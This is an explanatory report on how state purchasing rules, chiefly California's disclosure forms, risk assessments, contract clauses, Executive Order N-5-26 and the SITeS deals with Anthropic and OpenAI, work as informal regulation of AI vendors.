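# State Government Purchasing Rules as Unofficial Regulation of AI Systems

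## How state governments buy AI systems

American state governments buy artificial intelligence from private companies under contract, much as they buy other software. Each state has its own laws for procurement, the process of choosing, contracting for and paying for goods and services. Two offices are usually involved besides the agency that wants the product. A purchasing department runs competitions among vendors and sets standard contract terms. The state IT office, led by a chief information officer, sets technology policy and often approves technology purchases. In the past few years, these offices have written rules specifically for AI: disclosure forms, security approvals, vendor certifications, contract clauses and bans on particular products.

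State purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the state, so other companies can ignore them, which they could not do with a statute. State officials and outside advocates nevertheless describe purchasing as a way to influence how companies build and test AI without passing a law to regulate them. How far that can work depends on how the state makes a purchase, and California has published enough documents about one purchase to trace most of the process.

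### One purchase, from need to renewal

The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) collects the state's sales, fuel, tobacco, alcohol and cannabis taxes. In 2022–23 its call center answered more than 660,000 calls and 127,000 chat messages, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. Staff spent a lot of time searching manuals, law guides and web pages for answers, and some callers hung up. During peak filing periods, the department moved 280 employees from other work to cover the phones.

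The agency normally decides what it needs, and a state can apply an AI rule even at this early stage, for instance by requiring the agency to explain why it wants AI at all. California instead pushed agencies toward AI. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered departments to consider uses of generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, so the state asked vendors to solve CDTFA's problem with generative AI.

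In January 2024 the Department of General Services, California's purchasing department, issued a solicitation on CDTFA's behalf. A solicitation is a public request for bids or proposals that states what a seller must provide and prove. This one was a "Request for Innovative Ideas", in which the state published a problem statement and companies replied with concept papers. A rule in a solicitation affects more companies than a rule in a contract, because every bidder has to meet it, including those that lose.

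California then ran trials before committing money. It signed agreements with five vendors for five projects and paid each vendor $1, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). The state's Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) tried two products, including an assistant from the Sacramento company SymSoft Solutions that uses Anthropic's language model Claude.

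Serious security review began at this point, under the control of the state IT office (here the California Department of Technology). CDTFA's *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024) required SymSoft to build its tool inside a cloud environment managed by the Department of Technology. Before entering that environment, SymSoft had to list the cloud services it would use and who would have access to them. It also had to follow the state's cloud security guide, encrypt data, send its logs to the state's monitoring system, and block prompts containing sensitive information. The state owned the data the trial generated, and SymSoft could not use it outside the trial.

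Many purchases get a lighter review than this. The seller fills in a vendor security questionnaire, a standard list of questions on security and data handling. The answers often amount to an attestation, a signed statement that no outsider is required to check. Privacy officials may also be involved. Thirty-one states now have a chief privacy officer or equivalent, and many of these officers play a central role in technology procurement, according to *Privacy Persevering* (2026) by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO).

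A tool can pass every security check and still give wrong tax advice. The agreement covered accuracy separately in its acceptance criteria, which required SymSoft to show "document result accuracy" of at least 95 percent and faster responses than staff gave without AI. Up to 50 employees would then use the tool for 15 business days. CDTFA alone decided whether the results were good enough, and either side could end the agreement on 15 days' notice. But SymSoft wrote the test plan, ran the tests and compiled the report. The statement of work has no fixed set of test questions and no rule for marking a partly correct answer, so the meaning of 95 percent depended on a plan that SymSoft drafted and the state accepted.

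CDTFA chose SymSoft over the other product, and the governor announced the deal in April 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025) put the deal's value at up to $444,600 for one year. The system transcribes a call, strips out personal information, searches the reference material and drafts an answer, which the agent reviews before passing it on. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* reported that the department's initial analysis found the tool saved 1.5 percent of agents' time on calls, which the department estimated was enough to answer over 10,000 more calls a year.

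The agent's review is therefore the last check on accuracy. The state's own 2023 risk evaluation had warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, LAist reported. The contract is also between the department and SymSoft, and the taxpayer is not a party to it. A taxpayer who doubts the guidance can ask for a written opinion, risk relying on the spoken answer, or go to the Taxpayers' Rights Advocate, according to an expert quoted in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025).

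The one-year term ended in spring 2026. On April 28, staff of the Assembly Budget Committee (2026) were still asking what the final outcomes of the first five pilots were. The Government Operations Agency's report on the trials, which the California State Assembly (2026) lists among the agency reports it received, is dated May 7.

Renewal matters because new purchasing rules often exempt existing contracts until they expire. But an agency that depends on a system can find it hard to insist on new terms at renewal. In *Request for Approval*, Banuelos (2026) asked California's Franchise Tax Board, a state tax agency, to renew its call-center software, arguing that the agency could not do much of its revenue work without it. The request went to the board because the contract exceeded $2 million. Under a dollar threshold like this, whether senior officials review software depends on its price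 rather than its risk.

### Ways in without a competition

Much of the AI in state government never goes through the steps above. The simplest case is a free product. California gave departments Microsoft's Copilot Chat at no cost for a pilot period, as the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025). Employees can also open free accounts with public chatbots. Neither case involves a solicitation or invoice, so rules that take effect at the point of purchase do not apply, and the state has to rely on policies about what its staff may use.

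States generally let agencies make purchases below a set dollar amount with a few price quotes or none. A handful of monthly AI subscriptions will fall under most of these limits.

Agencies can also buy through agreements that already exist. A statewide contract is an agreement negotiated once, from which many agencies, and often cities and counties, can buy without a new competition. Resellers hold many of these contracts and sell other companies' products through them. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) listed several such paths for state departments, and the amount of AI review differed among them:

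| Path | What the department had to do |
|---|---|
| Existing cloud contract (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle) | Buy the AI model as it would any other cloud service |
| The state's online marketplace of pre-approved cloud products | Pick a product; no AI risk form |
| Direct contract with an AI vendor or a reseller | File the AI risk form and include the state's cloud and AI terms |

The Department of Technology reviews products in the marketplace once, in advance, for all buyers. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but an advance review can only cover a product in general. For example, the same chatbot might summarize meeting notes in one office and benefits applications in another.

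In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other governments then adopt. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. A strong clause in a shared contract would spread as easily as a weak one.

Kim and Kesari also note that an agency can acquire AI by renewing a broad technology contract for software that now has AI features. A vendor can even add an AI assistant before renewal, through an ordinary update under a contract the agency signed before anyone considered AI. The agency would have a say only if that contract already had a relevant clause, such as one requiring the vendor to give notice before turning on new AI functions.

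### Who does the checking

Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) found that most states are still early in adopting AI and very few have built it fully into core operations. According to Smart Cities Dive, NASCIO's 2025 survey of chief information officers found that 90 percent of states were running pilot projects and 51 percent were using a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Some states also use generative AI in purchasing itself, according to NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025).

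Most of the state officials who oversee AI are in new roles. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports the findings of a NASCIO survey of AI officers from 33 states and territories, published on November 17, 2026. At least 46 states now have someone in charge of AI, and 25 have an official with "AI" in the job title. In 2023, fewer than 20 percent of states had a chief AI officer or similar. Of the officials who responded, 76 percent were the first to hold their role as their state now defines it.

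Their authority is less complete than their titles suggest. While 72 percent have jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies, only 44 percent can set statewide AI policies and standards on their own, and just over half can enforce them. Some 56 percent reported no dedicated AI budget, and 75 percent named insufficient staffing among their biggest challenges. Formal oversight looks much more complete, as 97 percent have AI policies or guidance and 83 percent have a process for agencies to submit proposed uses of AI for review. With so few respondents, one official's answer moves a figure by about three points, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

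About three-quarters of respondents build on the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released it in 2023 as voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. It has four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for AI risk inside an organization, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. Unless a state specifies the evidence it wants, a vendor asked to follow the framework can comply with anything from thorough test results to a two-page policy.

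### The claim that buying can work like regulation

In *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which ordered work on new vendor certifications, California Governor Gavin Newsom called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior." Texas, Massachusetts and other states have acted on similar reasoning without stating it as directly.

Kim and Kesari call procurement the "first line of defense" because an agency may have signed a decade-long contract for an AI system by the time a legislature debates it. They add that contract language is politically easier to change than law. Their evidence, though, mostly concerns how little states have used this tool. They analyzed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3 percent, cybersecurity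 for 3.0 percent, and fairness and accountability for 2.4 percent. These percentages somewhat understate the importance of such provisions, since one well-drafted testing clause can matter more than fifty routine ones. They also don't show whether agencies enforce the clauses they have, or whether any vendor behaved differently because of one.

Purchasing rules could change what AI companies do by three separate routes, each of which needs its own evidence.

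Exclusion means that the state refuses to buy from a seller, or refuses a particular product. The established form is debarment, which bars a company from government contracts for a period, and a product ban is a narrower form. Evidence that exclusion changed what public bodies use could come from license counts, network logs or records from state-managed devices, if they show that employees used the product before the ban and stopped afterwards. A ban on a product nobody had bought is very weak evidence. Showing an effect on the company requires further evidence that it changed its conduct to become eligible again, or that a rival changed its own conduct to avoid the same treatment.

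Conditions on the product work differently because the state still buys, but on set terms, such as the 95 percent accuracy requirement at CDTFA. A signed clause is weak evidence that a condition worked, and an attestation is not much stronger. Better evidence would be a test report that the agency checked itself, a defect that the vendor repaired because the agency withheld acceptance, or a bidder that lost because it failed to meet the condition. A condition also may not bind the model's developer directly. SymSoft owed duties to the state, but Anthropic was not a party to the trial agreement, so any effect on how Anthropic tests Claude would have had to come through SymSoft, one of its many customers.

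Spillover occurs when a vendor changes its product for every customer because a state demanded the change. It would make purchasing most like regulation, because it would protect people who have no dealings with the state. The evidence would be a dated change in the vendor's general product, or in the testing it publishes, that follows the state's demand. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as a federal rule, a bigger customer or pressure from competitors. It would help to find that companies with no state business had not made the same change. Vendors can easily avoid spillover by selling governments a separate edition. The tool in the SymSoft trial was somewhat like a separate edition, since it ran in the state's own cloud under the state's own settings.

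Kim and Kesari put the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had collected. A contract of that size gives a vendor only a modest reason to rebuild a product it sells worldwide, so state purchasing rules seem most likely to affect other customers' products where many governments buy on the same terms.

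## California's disclosure form, risk assessment and vendor certification order

California's current rules for buying AI began with Executive Order N-12-23, which Governor Newsom signed on September 6, 2023, and which covered only generative AI. In response, state departments wrote purchasing guidelines, set up training for contract staff and published advice on how AI tools might affect vulnerable communities. The order also led to forms and contract terms that departments must use, and the purchasing rules have been revised several times since. In March 2026 Newsom signed another order, N-5-26, about certifications that vendors might one day have to sign, but it has so far led to much less than many accounts suggest.

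### The disclosure form

California first needed to know when a company was selling it generative AI. Government Technology reported that, from the day the first guidelines came out in 2024, every solicitation had to require vendors to identify any generative AI in the purchase. The rule initially covered only new solicitations, and the California Department of General Services' *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* left existing contracts for later.

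Bidders made the disclosure on Standard Form 1000. Some vendors feared that the state would use it to reject products containing AI. At an online forum, officials told them that the state wanted to learn where its agencies were using the technology, and the state's chief technology officer said the form would not be punitive, according to Industry Insider — California's *CDT, DGS to Begin Requiring Vendors to Report Generative AI*. Officials also asked resellers to check with manufacturers which products contained it. The next month the state renamed the form the "Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet", according to Industry Insider — California's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates*.

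The July 2024 version of the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) had six items. Bidders had to name every model in the product, with its version, owner and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They also had to name the company responsible for the application, describe the product, list its uses and give the subject area it was designed for. The last item, the only one about harm, required them to explain how the system "is not adversely affecting decisions" on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

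That item was a leading question, and a company could satisfy it with a paragraph of reassurance. Bidders did not have to provide any information on training data, error rates or test results. The only technical figure, the number of parameters, has little bearing on whether a tool is safe for a given job, and developers of commercial models often keep it secret.

The state dropped the form on February 20, 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) listed it as retired. According to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025), new solicitation language and contract terms would replace it.

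The new language is in *Chapter 2300* (2025) of the California Department of General Services' purchasing manual for the state. A bidder must notify the state in writing if it intends to deliver generative AI, or to use it on work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. A bidder that fails to do so may be disqualified. Departments cannot change the wording, and the chapter applies at any price, even to the purchase of a few subscriptions.

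The *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* in California's State Administrative Manual gives examples of the key phrase, including using AI to write source code, to run acceptance tests, to examine non-public data and to draft reports without human review. A contractor whose staff draft a report with a chatbot and then check it presumably does not have to disclose that use.

Two of the state's lawyers described the change in the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) as shifting the duty of notification to the bidder. Every bidder used to tick yes or no on a form and sign it. The change cut paperwork, but the state can no longer distinguish a bidder with no AI from one that never checked, because neither writes anything. According to the department's *Evaluation of Bids/Offers, Contract Award, and GenAI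 Disclosure* (2025), bids "may or may not include" a disclosure, so purchasing staff have to be ready for both.

At least one department, the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, went back to using a form. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025), revised eight months after the statewide form ended, restates the new clause as a direct question to the bidder.

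### The risk assessment

The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) requires a department's chief information officer to assess the risk when the department plans to buy generative AI. The Department of Technology based the assessment form, Statewide Information Management Manual (SIMM) 5305-F, on the NIST framework, according to the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*. The current version, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), is 28 pages long.

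The requirement covers purchases, renewals and systems that the state builds itself. It also covers free products if employees enter state data into them, so a free chatbot used this way formally needs an assessment even if it never goes through a purchasing office.

Part 1 of the form covers the vendor, the product, the model and its version, the work process that the tool will join, the safeguards the department plans and any AI features it will switch off. The department's security officer then rates how much harm would follow if the system leaked data, corrupted it or went down, on a federal scale called FIPS 199. That rating, the type of data and the intended use together determine the risk level:

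| Risk level | What puts a use there | Examples on the form |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Medical, financial or biometric records; water treatment ratios |
| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the output leads to decisions in public programs, no expert checks it against the source, or the system is critical or public-facing | Chatbots, code assistants, tax or legal guidance |
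| Low | No personal or confidential data, and either no decision is involved or an expert verifies the output | Grammar correction, summarization, translation, spam filters |

Each use receives the rating of its highest category. Because any personal data makes a use high risk, the rating depends more on what information goes into a tool than on how its errors could affect people. A tool that corrects the grammar of a letter containing someone's name is rated high risk. A public chatbot that gives tax guidance without handling personal details is rated moderate, even though wrong guidance could cost a taxpayer money.

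Part 2, for moderate and high-risk uses, opens with twenty required safeguards, which the department marks yes, no or not applicable. Many are specific, such as keeping data in the United States, encrypting it and opting out of any feature that would train a commercial model on it. Others are promises that nobody could verify from a form, for instance that the system "will not have the potential to degrade public services." Twelve written questions follow, on how people will know they are dealing with AI, how they can correct or appeal an error, how the department will catch false output, and whether the system makes decisions about the six areas of life listed on the old disclosure form.

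Testing plays a small part in this process. The department must describe how it will ensure that outputs are accurate, but there is no accuracy target and no field for the vendor's test results. The only question about testing concerns whether the system's risk level has changed. An appendix of sample safeguards lists running representative test cases across demographic groups as an option.

California requires a department that wants an AI tool to test it at the trial stage. Under the administrative manual, the department must run a proof of concept in an approved sandbox, where it validates the tool's performance and accuracy and addresses bias and hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact). A proof of concept may use only public data. This protects people's records, but the first trial of a tool for medical or benefit files therefore cannot use real ones.

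### Two purchases through the tiers

Summarization tools are among the low-risk examples, but the tier depends on the material being summarized. If a department uses AI to summarize position letters that trade groups have already published, and the letters contain no personal details, the use counts as low risk. The department can then fill in a shorter form, SIMM 150, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025). The form consists largely of checkboxes for common office tasks, each with suggested safeguards. For summaries, a qualified employee should validate the inputs and outputs. If the tool can search the web, the department must restrict it to the state's ca.gov sites.

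The short form is only for public information and excludes personal data, automated decision systems and anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare. When the state introduced it in October 2025, departments had to submit it before a purchase could proceed, according to the California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025). The department's later notice, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, relaxed this rule for office AI tools bought through new statewide contracts. For low-risk uses, the purchasing department keeps the form on file for future audits instead of submitting it. The state's administrative manual, as it stood in February 2025, had departments submit a risk assessment form for every risk level.

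If the letters come from members of the public and include names and addresses, the same tool becomes high risk, even if an employee checks each summary. The department could remove the personal details before the text reaches the tool, which is one of the sample safeguards, and then argue for a lower tier. But a person or another piece of software would have to remove them reliably. Email raises the same problem. The short form allows tools that draft templates and fill in repetitive responses, but its safeguards include turning off the automatic reading of emails, presumably because an ordinary inbox contains many names.

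If a department wants generative AI to read benefit claims and flag likely fraud, the use is high risk because claims contain Social Security numbers and bank details. Before releasing a solicitation, purchasing staff need the department's chief information officer to confirm that the purchase may go ahead. The officer completes both parts of the risk assessment. Part 2 also has signature lines for the parent agency's information and security officers. The department then sends the form to the Department of Technology, which it must consult on high-risk uses. The purchasing department's manual also requires extra contract terms.

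The Department of Technology can question the answers and suggest changes. For purchases through the statewide contracts, the buyer has to wait for its "review and recommendations" before proceeding, and under the general policy the buyer must consult it before awarding the contract. Neither rule gives the Department of Technology an explicit power to refuse, although an IT project that uses generative AI also goes through a separate planning and approval process. Oddly, the six areas of life in Part 2 do not include unemployment pay, food aid or other public benefits, so a department buying a system that decides who receives them could truthfully answer no to the question about access decisions. It would still have to describe how people can appeal an error.

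In both examples, officials in the department that wants the tool choose the rating and write the answers. The rating also determines how much outside scrutiny they get, since a form with a low rating can stay within the department. The Department of Technology has reserved the right to audit low ratings, which is the main protection against understated risk. Completed forms are confidential. That is reasonable for documents that describe a system's security, but it prevents researchers and losing bidders from checking whether departments rate similar uses in the same way.

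Since August 2025, the information officer has also had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer has reviewed the form. The labor relations officer has a different interest in the purchase but probably cannot judge a model's accuracy.

### What the contract adds

In February 2025 the state also added AI terms to its standard contracts. For cloud services, these are in the California Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions* (2025). A contractor must notify the state immediately if it plans to supply generative AI, or to use it on work that materially affects the contract. The state can order the contractor to stop supplying unreported AI, and if a failure to disclose has a material effect, it can treat the failure as a breach and end the contract. These terms should cover a vendor that adds an AI assistant through a routine update. The disclosure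 duty applies to older IT contracts when the parties next amend them.

The contractor must also ensure that its AI is "equitable, non-discriminatory, and reasonably well-designed" to avoid harmful and unlawful effects, and it is liable for any hallucination that harms its work for the state. It may not train AI on the state's non-public data without written permission. Departments need the state's approval before they change any of these terms, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

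For moderate and high-risk uses, departments add the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), the closest thing to a testing requirement in California's rules. The contractor must track the accuracy, relevance and bias of both its training data and the system's output over time. It must share its metrics, methods and underlying data with the state on request, and the state may audit them. It must also put a digital watermark or similar mark on AI-generated material that materially affects the work.

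Taken literally, the standard contract's training data term is very broad. It defines training data to include data used to test or validate a system, so a department could demand the data used to train and test a commercial language model. But the duty falls on the contractor, not the model's developer, and a company like SymSoft could hardly provide the data that Anthropic used to train Claude.

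The output term is much more practical. A department could ask each month for the share of wrong answers and the examples behind the figure. But it has to ask or agree on a schedule in advance, and the contractor picks the "suitable metrics", so it can meet the term with a lenient measure that overstates accuracy.

Every generative AI contract must have a contract manager, according to the State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI*, and much of the checking falls to this person once the system is running. The purchasing manual makes the contract manager responsible for continuously validating the system's output for errors, bias and fabricated content, with help from the department's AI expert. This is demanding work for someone who usually oversees contracts, and the manual leaves the choice of methods to each department.

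These documents show what California can demand from a vendor, but not that any company tested its model differently as a result. The best evidence on that question is in the completed assessments, which are confidential. The rules' clearest effect is probably on where state data goes, because the data terms are specific and departments cannot drop them on their own.

### Automated decisions and SB 892

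The risk assessment applied to the fraud example only because the tool was generative. Many fraud detection systems are not generative and instead give each claim a numerical score based on patterns in past cases. California's disclosure clause, risk assessment and AI contract duties apply to generative AI, so a department could buy a scoring system without any of them. Ordinary security and privacy rules would still apply, but the department would not have to answer the questions about appeals, errors and fairness, even if staff used the scores to decide whose benefits to delay.

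A 2024 bill, SB 892, would have closed much of this gap. It would have required the Department of Technology to write regulations for buying automated decision systems, which make decisions about people or help officials make them. An early draft in the California Legislature's records would have barred the state, starting August 1, 2025, from signing a contract for AI services unless the provider met the new standards.

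Later drafts were weaker in some respects. One required the department to wait until the state's privacy regulator had adopted its own rules or the legislature had passed a broader law on automated decisions, whichever came first. It also required the department to consider published principles on AI risk, where earlier wording had allowed it to apply them. The latest text in the California Legislature's records still required a detailed risk assessment procedure and referred to four published frameworks, including NIST's and the White House's March 2024 memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI.

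SB 892 did not become law. The Department of Technology's February 2025 letter on its AI policies cites three other bills from the same legislative session as the basis for those policies.

### Executive Order N-5-26, clause by clause

California issued order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. It has five numbered clauses, most of which had a 120-day deadline, July 28.

In clause 1, Newsom directed the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology to send him recommendations for new certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes", as far as existing procurement law allows. Companies would use them to "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against the misuse of their technologies. The order names three subjects and leaves room for others:

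- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images that people share without consent
- models that show harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful detention and surveillance

Several more steps would have to follow before a vendor could lose a contract under that text. The departments would have to make recommendations, and the governor would have to accept them. Purchasing officials would then have to write the certifications into solicitations, which existing law might not always allow. A department would then have to reject a bidder for refusing to sign or for giving a poor explanation, though the order does not specify whether a poor explanation would count against a bidder.

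Many commentators skipped these steps. The law firm Wiley, in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*, wrote that the state must develop certifications that "require" companies to attest to their safeguards. It also noted that the clause is not limited to AI vendors. Another law firm, Baker Botts, acknowledged in *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the order is not enforceable in itself but predicted that the agencies' actions "will bind companies". Its summary and DLA Piper's (2026) both kept the phrase "may be incorporated", under headings about new certification "requirements". The trade publication Industry Insider — California was closer to the text when it reported that the departments would recommend changes that let AI companies explain their policies. Daniel C. Kim, in *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good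 Start*, accurately described the order as laying the groundwork for new vendor standards.

Clause 2 of the order can keep a company eligible to sell to the state after the federal government designates it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers security, and it restricts the supplier's use in covered federal work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. The state's chief information security officer reviews any new designation. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments issue guidance so that state agencies can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response.

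This is the most definite of the purchasing clauses because one official's finding leads directly to guidance, but the order contains no test for what makes a designation improper. State guidance could not lift a federal restriction, so it would mainly reassure departments that might otherwise drop a supplier out of caution. A California department that uses federal money or works with a federal contractor might still avoid the supplier.

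In Clause 3, the governor again asked only for recommendations. The Government Operations Agency was to propose changes to the rules on which contractors the state considers responsible enough to hire, including its powers to suspend them or declare them ineligible. The aim is to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have "unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". Requiring a court finding makes the clause fairer to vendors but also much narrower. Companies often settle privacy suits without admitting anything, and such a settlement would not seem to count.

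The remaining clauses promote wider use of AI. Clause 4 directs agencies to give employees access to vetted generative AI tools, expand training and build a pilot website or app that organizes state services around events such as losing a home in a disaster or finding a job. It also calls for a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data, which could affect vendors too because it is to include "special contract provisions". Clause 5 orders guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) described this as the first of its kind nationwide.

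### After the July deadline

The state does not appear to have published the certification recommendations. The order required the departments to submit them to the governor but not to publish them, so the departments may well have delivered them on time.

A NationGraph newsletter (2026) gave a much more dramatic account, reporting that the two departments had set certification standards for vendors and that companies unable to meet them would be ineligible for California contracts. The newsletter did not name a document or quote any requirements, and no public state document appears to confirm its claims. It also mentioned a coming registry of certified vendors, which is not in the order.

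NationGraph counted nine AI-related requests for proposals in California in the 30 days to August 27, against a monthly average of 2.8 over the previous year, and concluded that agencies had been waiting for the new rules. But every buyer it named for that period was a local agency: the housing authority in Alameda, the building department in Los Angeles, the sanitation districts of Los Angeles County and the San Diego police. Newsom addressed his order to state departments, and local governments generally run their own purchasing. The newsletter also counted 17 such requests in July 2025, when no certification deadline was near.

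Judging by the state's own documents, vendors appear to be still bidding under the 2025 clause. After the deadline had passed, the California Department of General Services' version of the manual still had the February 2025 text in its section on evaluating bids. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed by Newsom on September 18, mainly concerns safety laws for AI developers. It mentions the March order in one introductory sentence and reports no new certifications. The state could have adopted a rule without publishing it, but that would be strange for something that bidders have to sign.

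### What a signed statement is worth

If the state adopts the certifications, each vendor would be describing its own conduct. The usual objection to attestation is that it proves little, since a company that sells a biased model can truthfully certify that it has a policy on bias. Careful and careless companies can sign the same sentence, so it does not help the buyer tell them apart. Clause 1 makes this worse because it covers "policies and safeguards" rather than results and does not provide for an outside check.

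One argument for attestation is that it requires someone at the company to find out whether a statement is true before signing it. If the statement turns out to be false, the state gains a ground for ending the contract. California's False Claims Act also allows the state to seek triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get public money. Attestation is also cheaper than an independent audit of every product, which would cost small vendors far more than it would cost Microsoft or Google and lead some to stop bidding.

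The strength of this reply depends on the wording, because the state can only enforce a statement that is specific enough to be false. California's standard cloud contract already has vendors keep a signed statement that meets this test. The statement, based on a federal form, covers how they develop software. Among other things, the vendor attests that it enforces multi-factor authentication across its development environments and checks for security vulnerabilities before each release. An investigator with access to the company's records could establish whether either claim was true. It is hard to imagine what evidence would disprove a statement that a company "has safeguards to prevent misuse."

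An AI certification could be just as specific. A vendor might name the model version it is selling, the test it ran for illegal images, the date and the failure rate, and promise to tell the state if a later version did worse. Clause 1 would allow this, since companies would have to explain their safeguards as well as attest to them, and an explanation can include numbers. Without such detail, a certificate would probably give vendors less reason to test than the contract terms they already sign, which make them liable for harmful hallucinations whatever their policies say. That liability covers only false output. For the illegal content and surveillance that Newsom's order addresses, the standard contract requires little beyond obeying the law and supplying AI that is "reasonably well-designed".

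## Statewide contracts that choose AI assistants for state workers

California has not published the AI certifications that Newsom's March 2026 order proposed, but since June it has made a few AI assistants much easier to buy than the rest, which gives it another way to influence which products its employees use.

California's Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) contracts opened on June 29, 2026. The California Department of Technology negotiates them, and state and local agencies can order from them without running a competition, as with other statewide contracts. The contracts are for low-risk general office work, according to the department's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026).

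A state department that wants a listed assistant fills in a risk assessment, gets a quote and submits an order on Form 20A. If it wants an assistant that is not on any state agreement, it has to make a separate purchase, usually by soliciting competing bids. The California Department of Technology allows a purchase without competition only in an emergency or when no other product meets the state's need, so an office that simply prefers one chatbot to another would struggle to qualify.

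The California Department of Technology wrote that agencies "may" use the SITeS contracts, so a listed assistant is a default and agencies can still take the longer route. By contrast, state departments must use the statewide contracts for enterprise technology unless they qualify for an exception that favors small businesses and businesses owned by disabled veterans, according to the California Department of General Services' *Enterprise Technology* (2025). Even without a requirement, a default probably has a strong effect on offices that see little difference between products that all draft emails and summarize reports.

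The contracts also cover more public bodies than the state's AI risk rules do. Departments under the governor must complete a risk form before ordering. The Department of Technology only encourages cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's control to assess the risks themselves, so a county could order an assistant from the list without any assessment.

### The Claude and ChatGPT deals

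Claude was the first assistant on the list. Newsom announced the agreement with Anthropic on the day the contracts opened. State agencies pay half price for each employee account. Anthropic also provides free training, technical help and advice from its developers on fitting Claude into an agency's work, according to *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026). Cities and counties get the same offer.

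Several departments were already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles used it for customer service, and the Department of Health Care Services used it for internal work on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Department of Technology and the state's emergency services office used it to find and patch security flaws in state code. The contract may therefore change how departments buy Claude more than whether they use it. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that many departments would move their usage to the new contract and that this was "very much our intent", according to Techmeme's *California strikes a deal with Anthropic to expand the use of Claude*.

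OpenAI announced its own agreement on December 4. State and local agencies can use ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organizations, with no monthly platform fee per user and 50 percent off usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026) reported that agencies do not have to commit to a minimum number of seats or amount of spending.

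*OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the deal also runs through SITeS and covers OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build the company's models into their own software. If this is right, a department could use a contract intended for office work to build a tool that screens benefit applications, for example. The department's own risk rating would then be the main safeguard.

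The two companies charge differently. Anthropic offers a discounted price per account, so an agency's costs rise with the number of accounts. Accounts under the OpenAI deal are free, and the agency pays for the amount of text the model processes. An office can try ChatGPT very cheaply, but next year's bill will be harder to predict.

California's size does not seem to have won it a better price from OpenAI. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) shows that in September OpenAI had offered the same terms to every state, local and tribal government in the country, alongside a new federal agreement. The terms waive the normal platform fee of $15 per user per month, which would save an agency with 1,000 users $180,000 a year in any state. California's agreement mainly adds a familiar way to order.

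Anthropic may have given California a better deal than it gives other US governments. It offers US governments a 40 percent discount (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*) and California 50 percent, but the two discounts may apply to different prices.

### Whether the March order led to the Anthropic deal

The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) called the Anthropic agreement the first major commercial deal to come from the framework in N-5-26, Newsom's March order. If so, the order has already affected which companies sell to the state.

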